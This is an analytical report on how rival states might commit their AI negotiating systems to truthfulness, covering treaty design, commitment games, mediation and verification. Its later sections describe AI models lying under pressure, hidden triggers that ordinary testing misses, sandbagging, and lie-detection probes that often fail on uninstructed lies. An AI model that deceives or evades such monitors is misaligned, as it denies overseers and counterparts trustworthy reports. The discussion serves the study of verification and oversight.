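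The European Union's AI Act contains no general duty to tell the truth. Article 5 bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and Article 50 requires AI systems to let people know they are dealing with a machine. Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A trade ministry's negotiating system might fall under the Act, but one that handled only the valley dispute probably would not.

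### How the Pentagon reacted to its supplier's limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a reason to doubt that two governments could rely for long on a vendor's refusal to let its systems lie as a substitute for a treaty.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not change Claude's guardrails (Novak, *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*, 2026). The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors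 on Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. According to Press Rundown, the majority held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continuing to integrate Claude into its systems a national-security risk.

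On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling is still the latest in the case.

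This dispute was about what the military may do with a model, and nobody asked the Pentagon to commit to being truthful with a rival. Although it is only one case, it suggests that a government will resist limits set by its supplier. A treaty limit is different because the government chooses it and gets the same limit on its rival in return. The Pentagon's own formula might even help, because if a country wrote the commitment into its domestic law, lying through a covered channel would no longer be a lawful purpose.

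The designation did not stop all military use of Anthropic's models. Novak describes reports from June that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. A department can evidently keep depending on a supplier it has blacklisted. A list of covered systems by company or model would soon be out of date, so an agreement should identify systems by the job they do and hold the government responsible for them regardless of who built them.

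### A commitment that states where it applies

Forethought's draft honesty policy, published in May 2026 as a rough research note, is a useful template for the scope clause. It is meant for an AI company that regularly deceives its own models in tests but wants them to believe some of what it tells them. A state is in a similar position if it uses ruses against a rival but wants that rival to believe what the state's negotiating system says.

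The company in the draft promises not to intentionally deceive its models in any statement between two designated tags. Only named administrators may use the tags, and software removes them from everyone else's messages. The company logs each use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report every quarter. The draft allows tagged falsehoods in training data, so that models can learn from real discussions of the policy, and in tests of models that the company has first trained not to trust the tags. The company promises much less outside the tags, but it still rules out fake offers of cooperation to models that do not know about the policy.

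Forethought does not want models to read anything into missing tags. That is reasonable if the company rarely uses tags, but it would not work between rivals. If the responder tagged its answers about troops but not its answer about shells, the demander would conclude that the responder was short of shells. Every statement in a registered channel should therefore fall under the agreement automatically, except labelled human claims. The protection against imitation, however, would work well between rivals. Neither state should be allowed to make an uncovered system look like a covered one, which would be equivalent to misusing a flag of truce.

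A clause along these lines could read:

> This agreement applies to every statement that a party sends through a registered channel, whoever composed it, and to every AI system that speaks officially for one party to the other. A covered system may relay a person's claim only if it names that person, labels the claim as outside the agreement and does not vouch for it. The agreement does not restrict what people say elsewhere, internal tests, or lawful ruses that no covered system confirms. Neither party shall present an uncovered system as a covered one.

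Forethought recommends that any real policy also state how firmly the company holds each commitment and how it can change them. For states, the risky change is removing a channel from the register, because a government could do this just before lying through that channel. A notice period of, say, 90 days would make this harder, because everything the channel carried would still have to be true until the period ended.

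## Making each side's commitment depend on the other's

In the payoff table, a state that commits only its own AI systems to truthfulness ends up worse off, and its rival does better by continuing to lie.

A one-sided pledge can be fully credible and still fail, because a rival who believes it can exploit it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that one side's unconditional pledge helps in some games, where giving up a threat encourages the other side to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, no such pledge leads to mutual cooperation.

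If the state makes its pledge conditional on the rival's, the rival can no longer get a payoff of 1.1125 by lying to a truthful partner. It gets 1 if it joins and 0.9375 if it stays out, so it should join.

When both states make pledges of this kind, however, neither pledge takes effect until the other does. A multilateral commitment avoids this problem because both sides enter it in one step. In the procedure that Zhu and colleagues study, each agent proposes what it will do, sees the other's proposal, and accepts or rejects the pair. The proposals bind the agents only if both accept. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and the best one for both players, without either agent having to show its code. A treaty that takes effect only once both states have ratified it has the same structure. But nothing forces states to keep their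 commitments the way the simulated environment in the experiments forces agents to.

The commitment has to come from the state, because the AI systems cannot simply promise each other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an agent's promise does not bind it when its owner can start and stop agents at will, since such an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose.

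### Two programs that read each other

The simplest self-enforcing version uses a pair of computer programs. Each player submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma once on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, credit this idea to Tennenholtz (2004).

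If "cooperate" means telling the truth, each program detects that the other matches it, and both tell the truth. A player that swaps in a lying program gains nothing, because the other program detects the difference and lies too. This works in a single encounter, without a court or a reputation.

Requiring identical code is also very brittle. Two ministries that built their systems separately would never have identical code, and even a reworded comment would count as betrayal. Oesterheld (2019) has a more forgiving design. With some small probability, say 5%, each program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The 5% rule stops the two from simulating each other forever. On average, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps with one program cooperating, and every earlier step copies that move. A program that always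 lies will face a truthful partner 5% of the time, giving it an average payoff of about 0.946, still less than the 1 it would get by cooperating.

### Revealing secrets only to a counterpart that is also bound

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this idea to players with private information. They call everything that a state knows and its rival does not the state's type. Each state hands its decisions to a device, such as a program, and the game runs as follows:

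1. Each state learns its own type and picks a device, without seeing the other's choice.
2. Each device examines the other device and decides whether to disclose its own state's type. It can stay silent, but it cannot disclose a false type.
3. Each device then acts for its state, using whatever the other has disclosed and a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss.

Suppose the two states have a plan $\mu$ that says what each should do for every pair of types $t$. Let $d_j$ be the device the plan requires of state $j$, and $d'_j$ the one it actually submits. State $i$'s device follows two rules:

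$$\text{disclose } t_i \text{ only if } d'_j = d_j, \qquad \text{action}_i = \begin{cases} \mu_i(t) & \text{if } d'_j = d_j \\ \tau_i(t_i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the punishment that holds $j$ to the lowest payoff $i$ can impose. A state that submits the wrong device therefore learns nothing and suffers the punishment.

Their folk theorem (the usual name for results about which outcomes self-interested players can sustain) says that this works for any feasible plan that leaves every type of each state at least as well off as the punishment would. In symbols, the payoff $x_j$ must satisfy

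$$x_j(t_j) \ge \max_{a_j} \mathbb{E}\big[u_j(t, a_j, \tau_i(t_i)) \mid t_j\big],$$

where $a_j$ is whatever $j$ might do in response to the punishment and $u_j$ is its resulting payoff. The converse also holds: every equilibrium of such a game meets this condition. The plans that qualify include efficient ones, which waste nothing on war.

An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) needed a second condition, incentive compatibility, because her players could only report their types and might lie. For every false type $s_j$ that a state could claim, it required

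$$x_j(t_j) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[u_j(t, \mu(s_j, t_i)) \mid t_j\big],$$

so that no type would gain by passing for another. This is the requirement that made peace so expensive in Fey and Ramsay's results, where a weak state had to get terms as good as a strong one's. With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices the condition drops out. A weak state may envy the strong state's terms, but it cannot get them by claiming to be strong. It can only disclose the truth or refuse to take part.

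### An army with a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar (2011) to show that the ability to prove one's strength may not be enough without conditions. The version here uses invented numbers and the roles from the valley dispute.

The responder's army is strong with probability 20% and wins a war 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak. War costs each side 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.6 to a strong responder and 0.2 to a weak one. Either type would accept an offer of 0.6, but that would leave the demander only 0.4. If the demander offers 0.2, the weak responder accepts, the strong one fights, and the demander averages 0.68. It therefore offers 0.2, and war follows whenever the responder is strong.

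The strong responder could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. A surprise attack on the right place would gain the demander 0.05 and cost the responder 0.1. An attack on the wrong place would cost the demander 0.1, so it won't attack on a guess. After an inspection, the demander would offer the strong responder 0.6 and then attack the weak point, leaving the responder with 0.5. The responder can get 0.6 by refusing the inspection and fighting, so it refuses.

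A conditional device solves this. The responder discloses everything, but only to a demander whose device commits it to leaving the weak point alone and to giving a strong responder 0.7 and a weak one 0.2. War is avoided, the strong responder gains 0.1, the weak one loses nothing, and the demander's average rises from 0.68 to 0.70. The plan would fail if the responder could lie, because a weak responder would claim to be strong to get 0.7.

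A truthful AI system has an advantage over inspectors because it can say how strong the army is and decline to say where the weak point lies. DiGiovanni and Clifton also find that partial disclosure is sometimes enough. But if the demander wants to check the answer, the responder again risks exposing the weak point. The devices in the example also restrict both what the demander says and what it does, while a truthfulness agreement restricts only speech. A responder that has to reveal something dangerous therefore needs a separate promise that the demander will not exploit it.

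### What the theorem assumes

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal, and write that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the transparency and ability to commit that it requires. The most awkward assumption for a truthfulness agreement is that nobody can disclose a false type, because this assumes the reliable disclosure that the agreement is supposed to create.

The devices must also be able to read each other. A state would have to show that the code it shared is the code it runs, and sharing the code might reveal secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the two agents could inspect each other fully in a sealed computing environment and send out only what each device had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would erase everything inside it. They add that a neural network's commitments may be hidden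 in its parameters, so systems trained separately may not understand each other unless their developers cooperate.

The theorem's punishments raise a different problem, because a device carries them out even when that hurts its own side. A state could use such a device to bind itself to start a war unless it received nine tenths of the valley, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that powers of commitment enable extortion and brinkmanship. A truthfulness agreement should use a much milder punishment, in which one side's violation releases the other from its own duty. This can support fewer deals than the theorem allows, but it is enough to make both states better off in the payoff table.

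Because the punishment is so mild, it matters more when states sign. DiGiovanni and Clifton's players choose their devices after learning their types. In the valley example, a state gains 0.175 from hearing the truth when it is the demander, and when it is the responder, it loses the amount by which its war cost exceeds 0.1 if it tells the truth. A state that already knew its war cost was above 0.275 would therefore lose by signing, unless refusing would reveal its weakness. States should find it easier to sign before they know which of them will be short of shells in the next dispute.

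### An AI agent that refuses to break the treaty

States can get part of the way with law and training. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies the authors of *Treaty-Following AI* as Maas and Olasunkanmi. The agent they describe, which obeys its state except where an order would breach a designated treaty, treats that treaty as a built-in limit and does not weigh up whether a breach would pay. For the valley dispute, the text might read:

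> While this agreement is in force for both parties, no covered system shall state as fact to the other party anything that its government knows, or should know, to be false. A covered system ordered to do so shall refuse and treat the question as if it had received no such order.

Now the demander's system asks how long the responder's army could fight, and a minister orders the responder's system to say "two years". The depot records show that the army could fight for only four months. Before answering, the system works through the steps that *Treaty-Following AI* proposes. It notices that seeking good terms is lawful but that the statement may not be. It finds the relevant provision and considers how to read it. The minister's lawyers might argue that "two years" is a forecast rather than a statement of fact, so the system looks for rulings on that point by the treaty's tribunal. It then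 estimates how likely the statement is to breach the treaty and compares that with the legal risk the treaty allows. If the estimate is 95% and the limit is 5%, it refuses and tells the minister what it can lawfully do.

The last words of the clause determine what the system tells the demander. It says "four months" if it normally answers questions about shells, and declines to answer if shells are on the list of subjects it never discusses. Without those words, it might decline only when someone ordered it to lie, and its refusal would reveal the shortage.

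The opening words also need care, because if the system itself decided whether the agreement was still in force, the minister could tell it that the other side had cheated and that it was now free to lie. Suspension should therefore take effect only when the other government has received notice. This leaves the honest side exposed until it discovers a breach, a delay that doesn't arise when programs read each other's code.

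By default, the agent would interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading the words in good faith and in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The agent would also have to consider how the parties have since applied the treaty, and *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a state could plant false records of this practice online to sway the other side's agents. Each state would also want its own agent to choose whichever defensible reading favours that state. The Convention lets parties give terms a special meaning, so they could define "state as fact" themselves and set up a tribunal to rule on hypothetical cases in advance. Both sides' agents would then work from the same authenticated rulings.

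*Treaty-Following AI* recommends against making the agent a legal person because that would blur the state's responsibility for it. Instead, it relies on the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. These attribute to a state the acts of its organs and of bodies exercising governmental authority, even when they exceed their instructions. They also cover conduct that the state directs, controls or later adopts as its own. However, the commission's commentary requires an act of state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". People deploy and instruct every government agent, which may meet this requirement, but the treaty can remove any doubt by declaring that each covered system's statements are the state's own. This would also close a loophole, since an agent might otherwise reason that the treaty binds only states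 and so does not apply to it.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) treats it as an unproven technical assumption that an AI can reflect on a legal question and then refuse an illegal order. The evidence on legal skill is fairly good. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a 2025 experiment in which AI-written submissions to a leading international law moot court earned average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. It is more doubtful that an agent's written reasoning actually drives its decision. The article suggests that the parties could test the agents until both accept their conclusions, however the agents reach them. A truthfulness clause suits such testing better than most treaties would, because it forbids false statements, and testers can order the agent to make them thousands of times.

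An agent of this kind restores the safeguard that a diplomat provides by refusing to lie, but this does not help if the ministry has already falsified the records the agent reads.

### A mediator that only recommends

Both designs so far require each state to be candid with its rival. Each state could instead confide in a mediator without its rival listening. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study a mediator that has no information of its own and no power to enforce anything. It hears each side privately, then either recommends how to divide what is in dispute or quits, in which case the states go to war.

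Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and war destroys 30% of the valley's value. Evenly matched states can each expect 0.35 from fighting, while a strong state that fights a weak one takes all of the remaining 0.7. Solving the model of Hörner and colleagues for these numbers gives the mediator the following rule:

- If both states say they are weak, it recommends an equal split.
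- If one says it is strong and the other weak, it recommends 0.7 for the strong state 62.5% of the time and an equal split otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, it recommends an equal split half the time and walks away the other half.

When the mediator proposes an equal split, a strong state can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. The chance that the rival is strong is 4/7, so fighting is worth $\frac{4}{7} \times 0.35 + \frac{3}{7} \times 0.7 = 0.5$, the same as the split, and the state may as well accept. A weak state could win better terms by claiming to be strong, but it would then risk the mediator withdrawing and leaving it to fight a strong rival. With these numbers the possible gain and the risk cancel out, so a weak state has no reason to lie.

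| Arrangement | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| **Direct talks in which both sides report truthfully** | 20% |
| **Mediator that can only recommend** | 12.5% |
| **Arbitrator that can enforce its decision** | 12.5% |
| **Truthful systems on both sides, fully believed** | 0% |

Hörner and colleagues prove in general for their model that the mediator does exactly as well as an arbitrator with the power to enforce. Mediation beats direct talks because a weak state admits its weakness more readily when its rival may never learn of the admission. But the mediator has to be willing to abandon the talks and let a war happen. If it cannot commit to that, they say, mediation may be no better than direct talks.

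The advantage also depends on the secret being military strength. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, prove that when the secret is war costs or resolve, a mediator that knows only what the two sides tell it achieves nothing they could not achieve by themselves, because they will lie to it for the same reasons they lie to each other. In the original valley dispute, where only the responder's war cost is secret, such a mediator would not help. A mediator with its own sources can help, as when Robert Gates took American intelligence and war-gaming results to India and Pakistan in 1990. Fey and Ramsay also re-examined a data set of 688 disputes and found that mediators who only carried information, without independent sources, had no significant effect on whether disputes ended.

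Even in the favourable case, mediation did not make peace more frequent in the laboratory. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had a computer apply the best mediation rule to pairs of participants, who knew the rule. Participants were more honest with the computer than with each other, but the best outcome breaks down if even a few weak players pretend to be strong. In the example above, a strong state is only just willing to accept an equal split, and it will fight if it suspects that some states claiming to be strong are bluffing.

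If each state's AI system had to tell the mediator the truth, the mediator would never need to walk away to discourage lies. It could also learn each army's strength and weak point while passing on only the terms. Two states unwilling to be candid with each other might accept this if they could find a mediator able to keep both their secrets.

### If a state can retrain its AI

The obvious objection is that a government can retrain or replace any system it controls, so it could swap a treaty-following agent for a lying one within days. Matching programs bind a player only because the player cannot change its program after submitting it. *Treaty-Following AI* raises a version of this problem, since developers constantly release new models and each one would have to inherit the limit.

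One reply is to lock the certified model and have the other side confirm that nobody has altered it, which depends on the checks in the next section. Another is to make each treaty-following model responsible for ensuring that its successors obey the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would accept this, because the model would need extensive access to government networks and authority over them, which would be dangerous if the model were misaligned. They are surely right, and a state shouldn't give its current AI system control over the next one for the sake of a border treaty.

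A more modest reply is that retraining a system is slower and harder to hide than giving it an order. A minister can have an ordinary system lie within a minute, but getting a treaty-following agent to lie requires engineers, a new model, tests and a cover story, and any of the people involved may refuse or leak the plan. The agreement could add to the delay by extending the 90-day notice period for removing a channel to changes in a covered system, except for urgent security repairs, which the other side could review afterwards. Many lies about shells would be useless by then because the talks would be over.

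This works well against a lie that a government thinks of during a crisis. It does much less against a lie planned years ahead, because the government can train two models from the start, show one to the inspectors and connect the other to the channel.

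## Verifying that the other side's AI is truthful

A government could cheat by connecting an uncertified model to the channel. It could also leave the certified model in place, knowing that it will lie in a situation the inspectors never tested, or give an honest model false stock figures. A demander that wants to rely on the answer "two years" therefore has to check for all three.

| What to check | Evidence that would settle it | Where the evidence falls short |
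|---|---|---|
| **The certified system is the one speaking** | Every message matches what the certified model produces from the same inputs | Both sides must trust the hardware or the premises |
| **That system does not lie under pressure** | Tests that resemble a real crisis, and readings from inside the model | Tests miss rare lies, and detectors fail on some kinds of lie |
| **Its government gives it true information** | Depot visits, sealed records and people who know the stocks | Much of this evidence is a military secret |

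The weakest point in verification is the information a government gives its own AI system. A government that wants to deceive will look for the easiest method, and changing a number in an inventory file may take only one official and doesn't alter the model that inspectors certified.

### Confirming which model is speaking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI rules into several tasks, including confirming that a declared model produced the outputs attributed to it and searching for hidden data centres. The search is mostly unnecessary for a truthfulness agreement, because a secret model breaks the agreement only if its outputs are sent through a registered channel. There is also less computing to check, since a negotiating system might need a few racks, while the paper covers thousands of chips running for months.

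A check on the valley talks could combine their ideas with those of Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*:

1. When inspectors certify the model, they compute a hash of its code and its weights, the numbers that training produced. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes but does not reveal the contents.
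2. The model runs in a Trusted Execution Environment, a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The chip reports the hash of whatever it has loaded.
3. Before each answer goes out, the responder hands over a hash of everything the model read, including secret files.
4. A computer that both sides trust later reruns the exchange with the certified weights and the recorded inputs, and compares the result with the message the demander received.

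*If you can't trust then verify* proposes a similar arrangement for whole data centres, in which the verifier's device can read every output leaving the building but can release only hashes. Negotiators have an easier task because the demander already holds a copy of every message. Rerunning an answer takes about as much computation as producing it, so the computer could check all of them and would detect even a single substituted answer. This check requires the model to give the same output each time. Small differences in how chips carry out arithmetic can change a word, and Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control them.

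They describe six layers of verification, any of which could in principle work alone. None is both ready and reliable against a determined state.

| Layer | What it could show | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Which model and code a chip has loaded | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| **Network taps** | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis needs research |
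| **Analog sensors, such as power meters** | Whether a data centre's activity adds up | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Whether staff know of a substitution | Ready, but dependent on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews with staff** | The same, through inconsistent accounts | Has precedents, but staff may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Whatever spies and intercepts reveal | Has precedents, but others cannot easily check the findings |

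Scher and Thiergart reached a similar judgement. They expected minimal versions of secure evaluation soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They thought most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research. One exception was a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. The field is also small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, which drew about 40 people.

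Physical access can make up for much of this. MIRI, which published Scher and Thiergart's report, suggests in its *Summary* (2026) that inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and look for tampering, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. For a single negotiating system, the two states could lock the certified machine in a room with seals and guards from both sides. This is intrusive, but it needs no new chips and makes the model's identity the easiest of the three things to check.

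### Testing honesty under pressure

The certified model may still lie. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released MASK, a direct test for lying. The tester first asks a neutral question to learn what the model believes, then creates a situation that rewards a false answer. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy*, none of the 30 models in the original study stayed honest in more than half the cases. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and telling models to always be honest helped only slightly.

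Some later models do much better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for most of the models it compared but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which still means about one answer in 22 was not honest. But Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

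The part of the MASK benchmark closest to a negotiation gives the model private facts and pressures it to tell the user something else. According to Scale AI, these questions make up 27% of the private set. Another 11% test whether a model will defend a falsehood it has already told. Treaty inspectors could build a similar but much larger test, using fictional stockpile records and fictional orders from a minister to overstate the numbers. Each side should write its own questions and keep them secret so that the other cannot train a system to pass them.

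The test conversations should also be long. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a multi-step deception game, and found no statistically significant relationship. A sample of 12 models could reveal only a strong relationship, but a good score on single questions is not enough to certify a negotiator.

Inspectors should also test the AI on political subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested Chinese models that give false answers on censored topics, and three of the most capable scored below 30% for honesty. A ministry that built its negotiating system on such a model could pass on falsehoods that nobody had ordered for the talks.

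### Why tests miss a rare lie

Suppose a system lies at random in 1% of its answers. The chance that it answers $n$ independent questions truthfully is $0.99^n$, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie needs

$$1 - 0.99^n \ge 0.95, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

If an AI lies in 1% of its answers, an inspector needs to ask 299 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one lie, which is easy. At a lie rate of 0.01%, the inspector would need about 30,000. Unwanted behaviour can be that rare. Anthropic found some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, all aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

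A lie in a crisis is unlikely to be random. A system might answer truthfully for years and lie only when its own army is short of shells and the rival is mobilising. If one test question in 1,000 recreates that situation and the system lies in half of those cases, its overall lie rate is 0.05%, and the tester needs about 6,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. If no question recreates the situation, asking more questions like them will not help. Asking about shells in hundreds of different wordings doesn't help much either, because the answers are not independent. A model may also contain a hidden trigger, an input that changes its behaviour, and ordinary testing cannot rule this out.

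Checking real answers at random has the same weakness. If a system gives 50,000 answers in a year and one is a decisive lie, a judge who checks 1,000 at random has a 2% chance of picking it. The judge would do better to focus on the subjects where a lie matters most. If 500 of the answers concern ammunition, troop numbers and mobilisation, checking all 500 would take half the work and would include any lie on those subjects.

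Even a developer with complete access can miss a model's failures in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught and that appeared when the company used a model internally for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures it had seen, and added closer monitoring before restoring limited access.

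A long task is a different setting from a negotiation, and OpenAI was not trying to hide anything from itself. Foreign inspectors would have less access and less help from their host. But they could give the system two files that differ only in whether the truth is welcome to its government, and compare its answers. One file might show enough shells for two years, and the other enough for four months. Detecting a small difference would take many questions. If the system gave false answers to 10% of the questions about welcome facts and 16% of those about unwelcome ones, inspectors would need about 500 independent questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

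### Reading lies from inside the model

A probe might catch a lie even when the reply looks plausible. It is a simple classifier that reads a network's hidden states, the numbers inside it as it produces a reply. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives an example of how to train one. Researchers ask a model whether a statement is true and instruct it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They label a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. They then train the probe to recognize the hidden states that accompany lies.

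The probes' results vary widely with the kind of lie. The table shows how many deceptive cases they caught and how often they raised a false alarm in two sets of experiments, from *Telling FIBS* (2026) and *AgentDecept* (2026).

| Experiment | Deception | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling FIBS** | False denials of a hidden goal | 94% | 2% |
| **AgentDecept** | Falsification by an AI agent | 56.8% | 2% |
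| **AgentDecept, stricter threshold** | Falsification by an AI agent | 18.9% | 1% |
| **AgentDecept** | Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 35.9% | 2% |

*Telling FIBS* also reports encouraging results on politically motivated falsehoods. On all but the smallest model, its probes scored a lie higher than a true statement at least 98% of the time. They did much worse on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, where the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

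The most worrying result for a treaty comes from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Its detectors were nearly perfect on lies that researchers had instructed a model to tell, but when the model lied without instructions, they rated the lie as more deceptive than a matched true answer only 53% to 72% of the time. A negotiating system that had learned in training to inflate its figures would be lying without instructions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another, particularly if nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

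Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose 10 of the 50,000 answers in a year are lies. A probe that catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of true answers would find about nine of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm could justify more questions, but the agreement would soon collapse if a government treated every alarm as a breach.

Probes normally require access to the other side's model. *AgentDecept* suggests this may not always be necessary. Its probe read the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini. The demander could likewise replay the messages it received through its own model and probe that model's hidden states. But such a probe can use only what is in the transcript, so it has little chance of catching a false shell count if nothing else in the transcript suggests deception.

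### Checking what the government tells its own system

An honest system with a false stock file will pass every test so far. The demander has to compare the file with the depots, and in principle this takes very little effort. Suppose the responder claims two years' worth of shells, divided equally among 48 depots. It really has four months' worth, which fills eight depots and leaves 40 empty. If the demander's inspectors choose two depots at random, the chance that both are full is

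$$\frac{8}{48} \times \frac{7}{47} \approx 2.5\%,$$

so they have a 97.5% chance of exposing the lie. The visits must happen at the same time, or lorries could carry shells from one depot to the next. The real difficulty is that inspectors who can choose any depot need a list of all 48, which is also a list of targets.

Hashes can help here too. The responder could number its depots and hand over a separate hash of each location. The demander then picks two numbers, and the responder reveals only those locations. To cheat, the responder might list each full depot six times under different numbers. Two visits would have only an 11% chance of landing at the same place, but five visits would have a 75% chance of including a repeat. More visits therefore give the demander more confidence but reveal more locations.

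Lawfare describes a broader set of techniques, called privacy-preserving computation, that let one state run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct. The responder could use them to prove that "four months" follows from its stock records without showing the records. The proof cannot establish that the records match what is in the depots. The proof would be more convincing if the responder had handed over a hash of the records every week since before the dispute, because false records would then have to stay consistent for years.

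People are the other source of evidence. Depot staff know what is on the shelves, and the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues consider ready could cover both them and AI engineers. Whistleblowing would not expose a false record that only one official knows about, but a shortage on the scale of 40 empty depots would be hard to hide from the people who work there.

### When inspection gives too much away

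Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse inspections that would serve them both. An agreement needs a high enough chance of detection to deter cheating, but the same inspections may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit. Let $\underline{\tau}$ be the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and $\overline{\tau}$ the highest that inspections can provide before the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. When states cannot learn enough by spying, an agreement is possible only if

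$$\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}.$$

If deterring cheating requires an 80% chance of detection, but any chance above 60% exposes the depots to attack, no inspection scheme will work. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. They also prove that without this trade-off, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could inspect more.

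Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed to search the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the office that both concealed his weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors mainly to stay alive, while Baliga and Sjöström explain his behaviour as deliberate ambiguity. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the United States mistook a state protecting its secrets for one hiding a breach, and parties to a truthfulness agreement could make the same mistake.

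Their interwar evidence is even closer to the valley dispute. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but did not agree to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty warned that some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level" and were tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain feared that inspectors would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then doubt Britain's promise of protection.

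During the Cold War, the superpowers made some progress when monitoring became less intrusive. Satellites made SALT I possible without inspectors on the ground. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed access to one production facility on each side, with a sensor to show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

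In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology make this trade-off worse. The first is that outsiders can't easily distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. The second is integration, meaning that the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy, so inspecting it exposes more secrets. Of the 24 military technologies they studied, states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost all that were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, such as drones and cyber weapons. They call this combination the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

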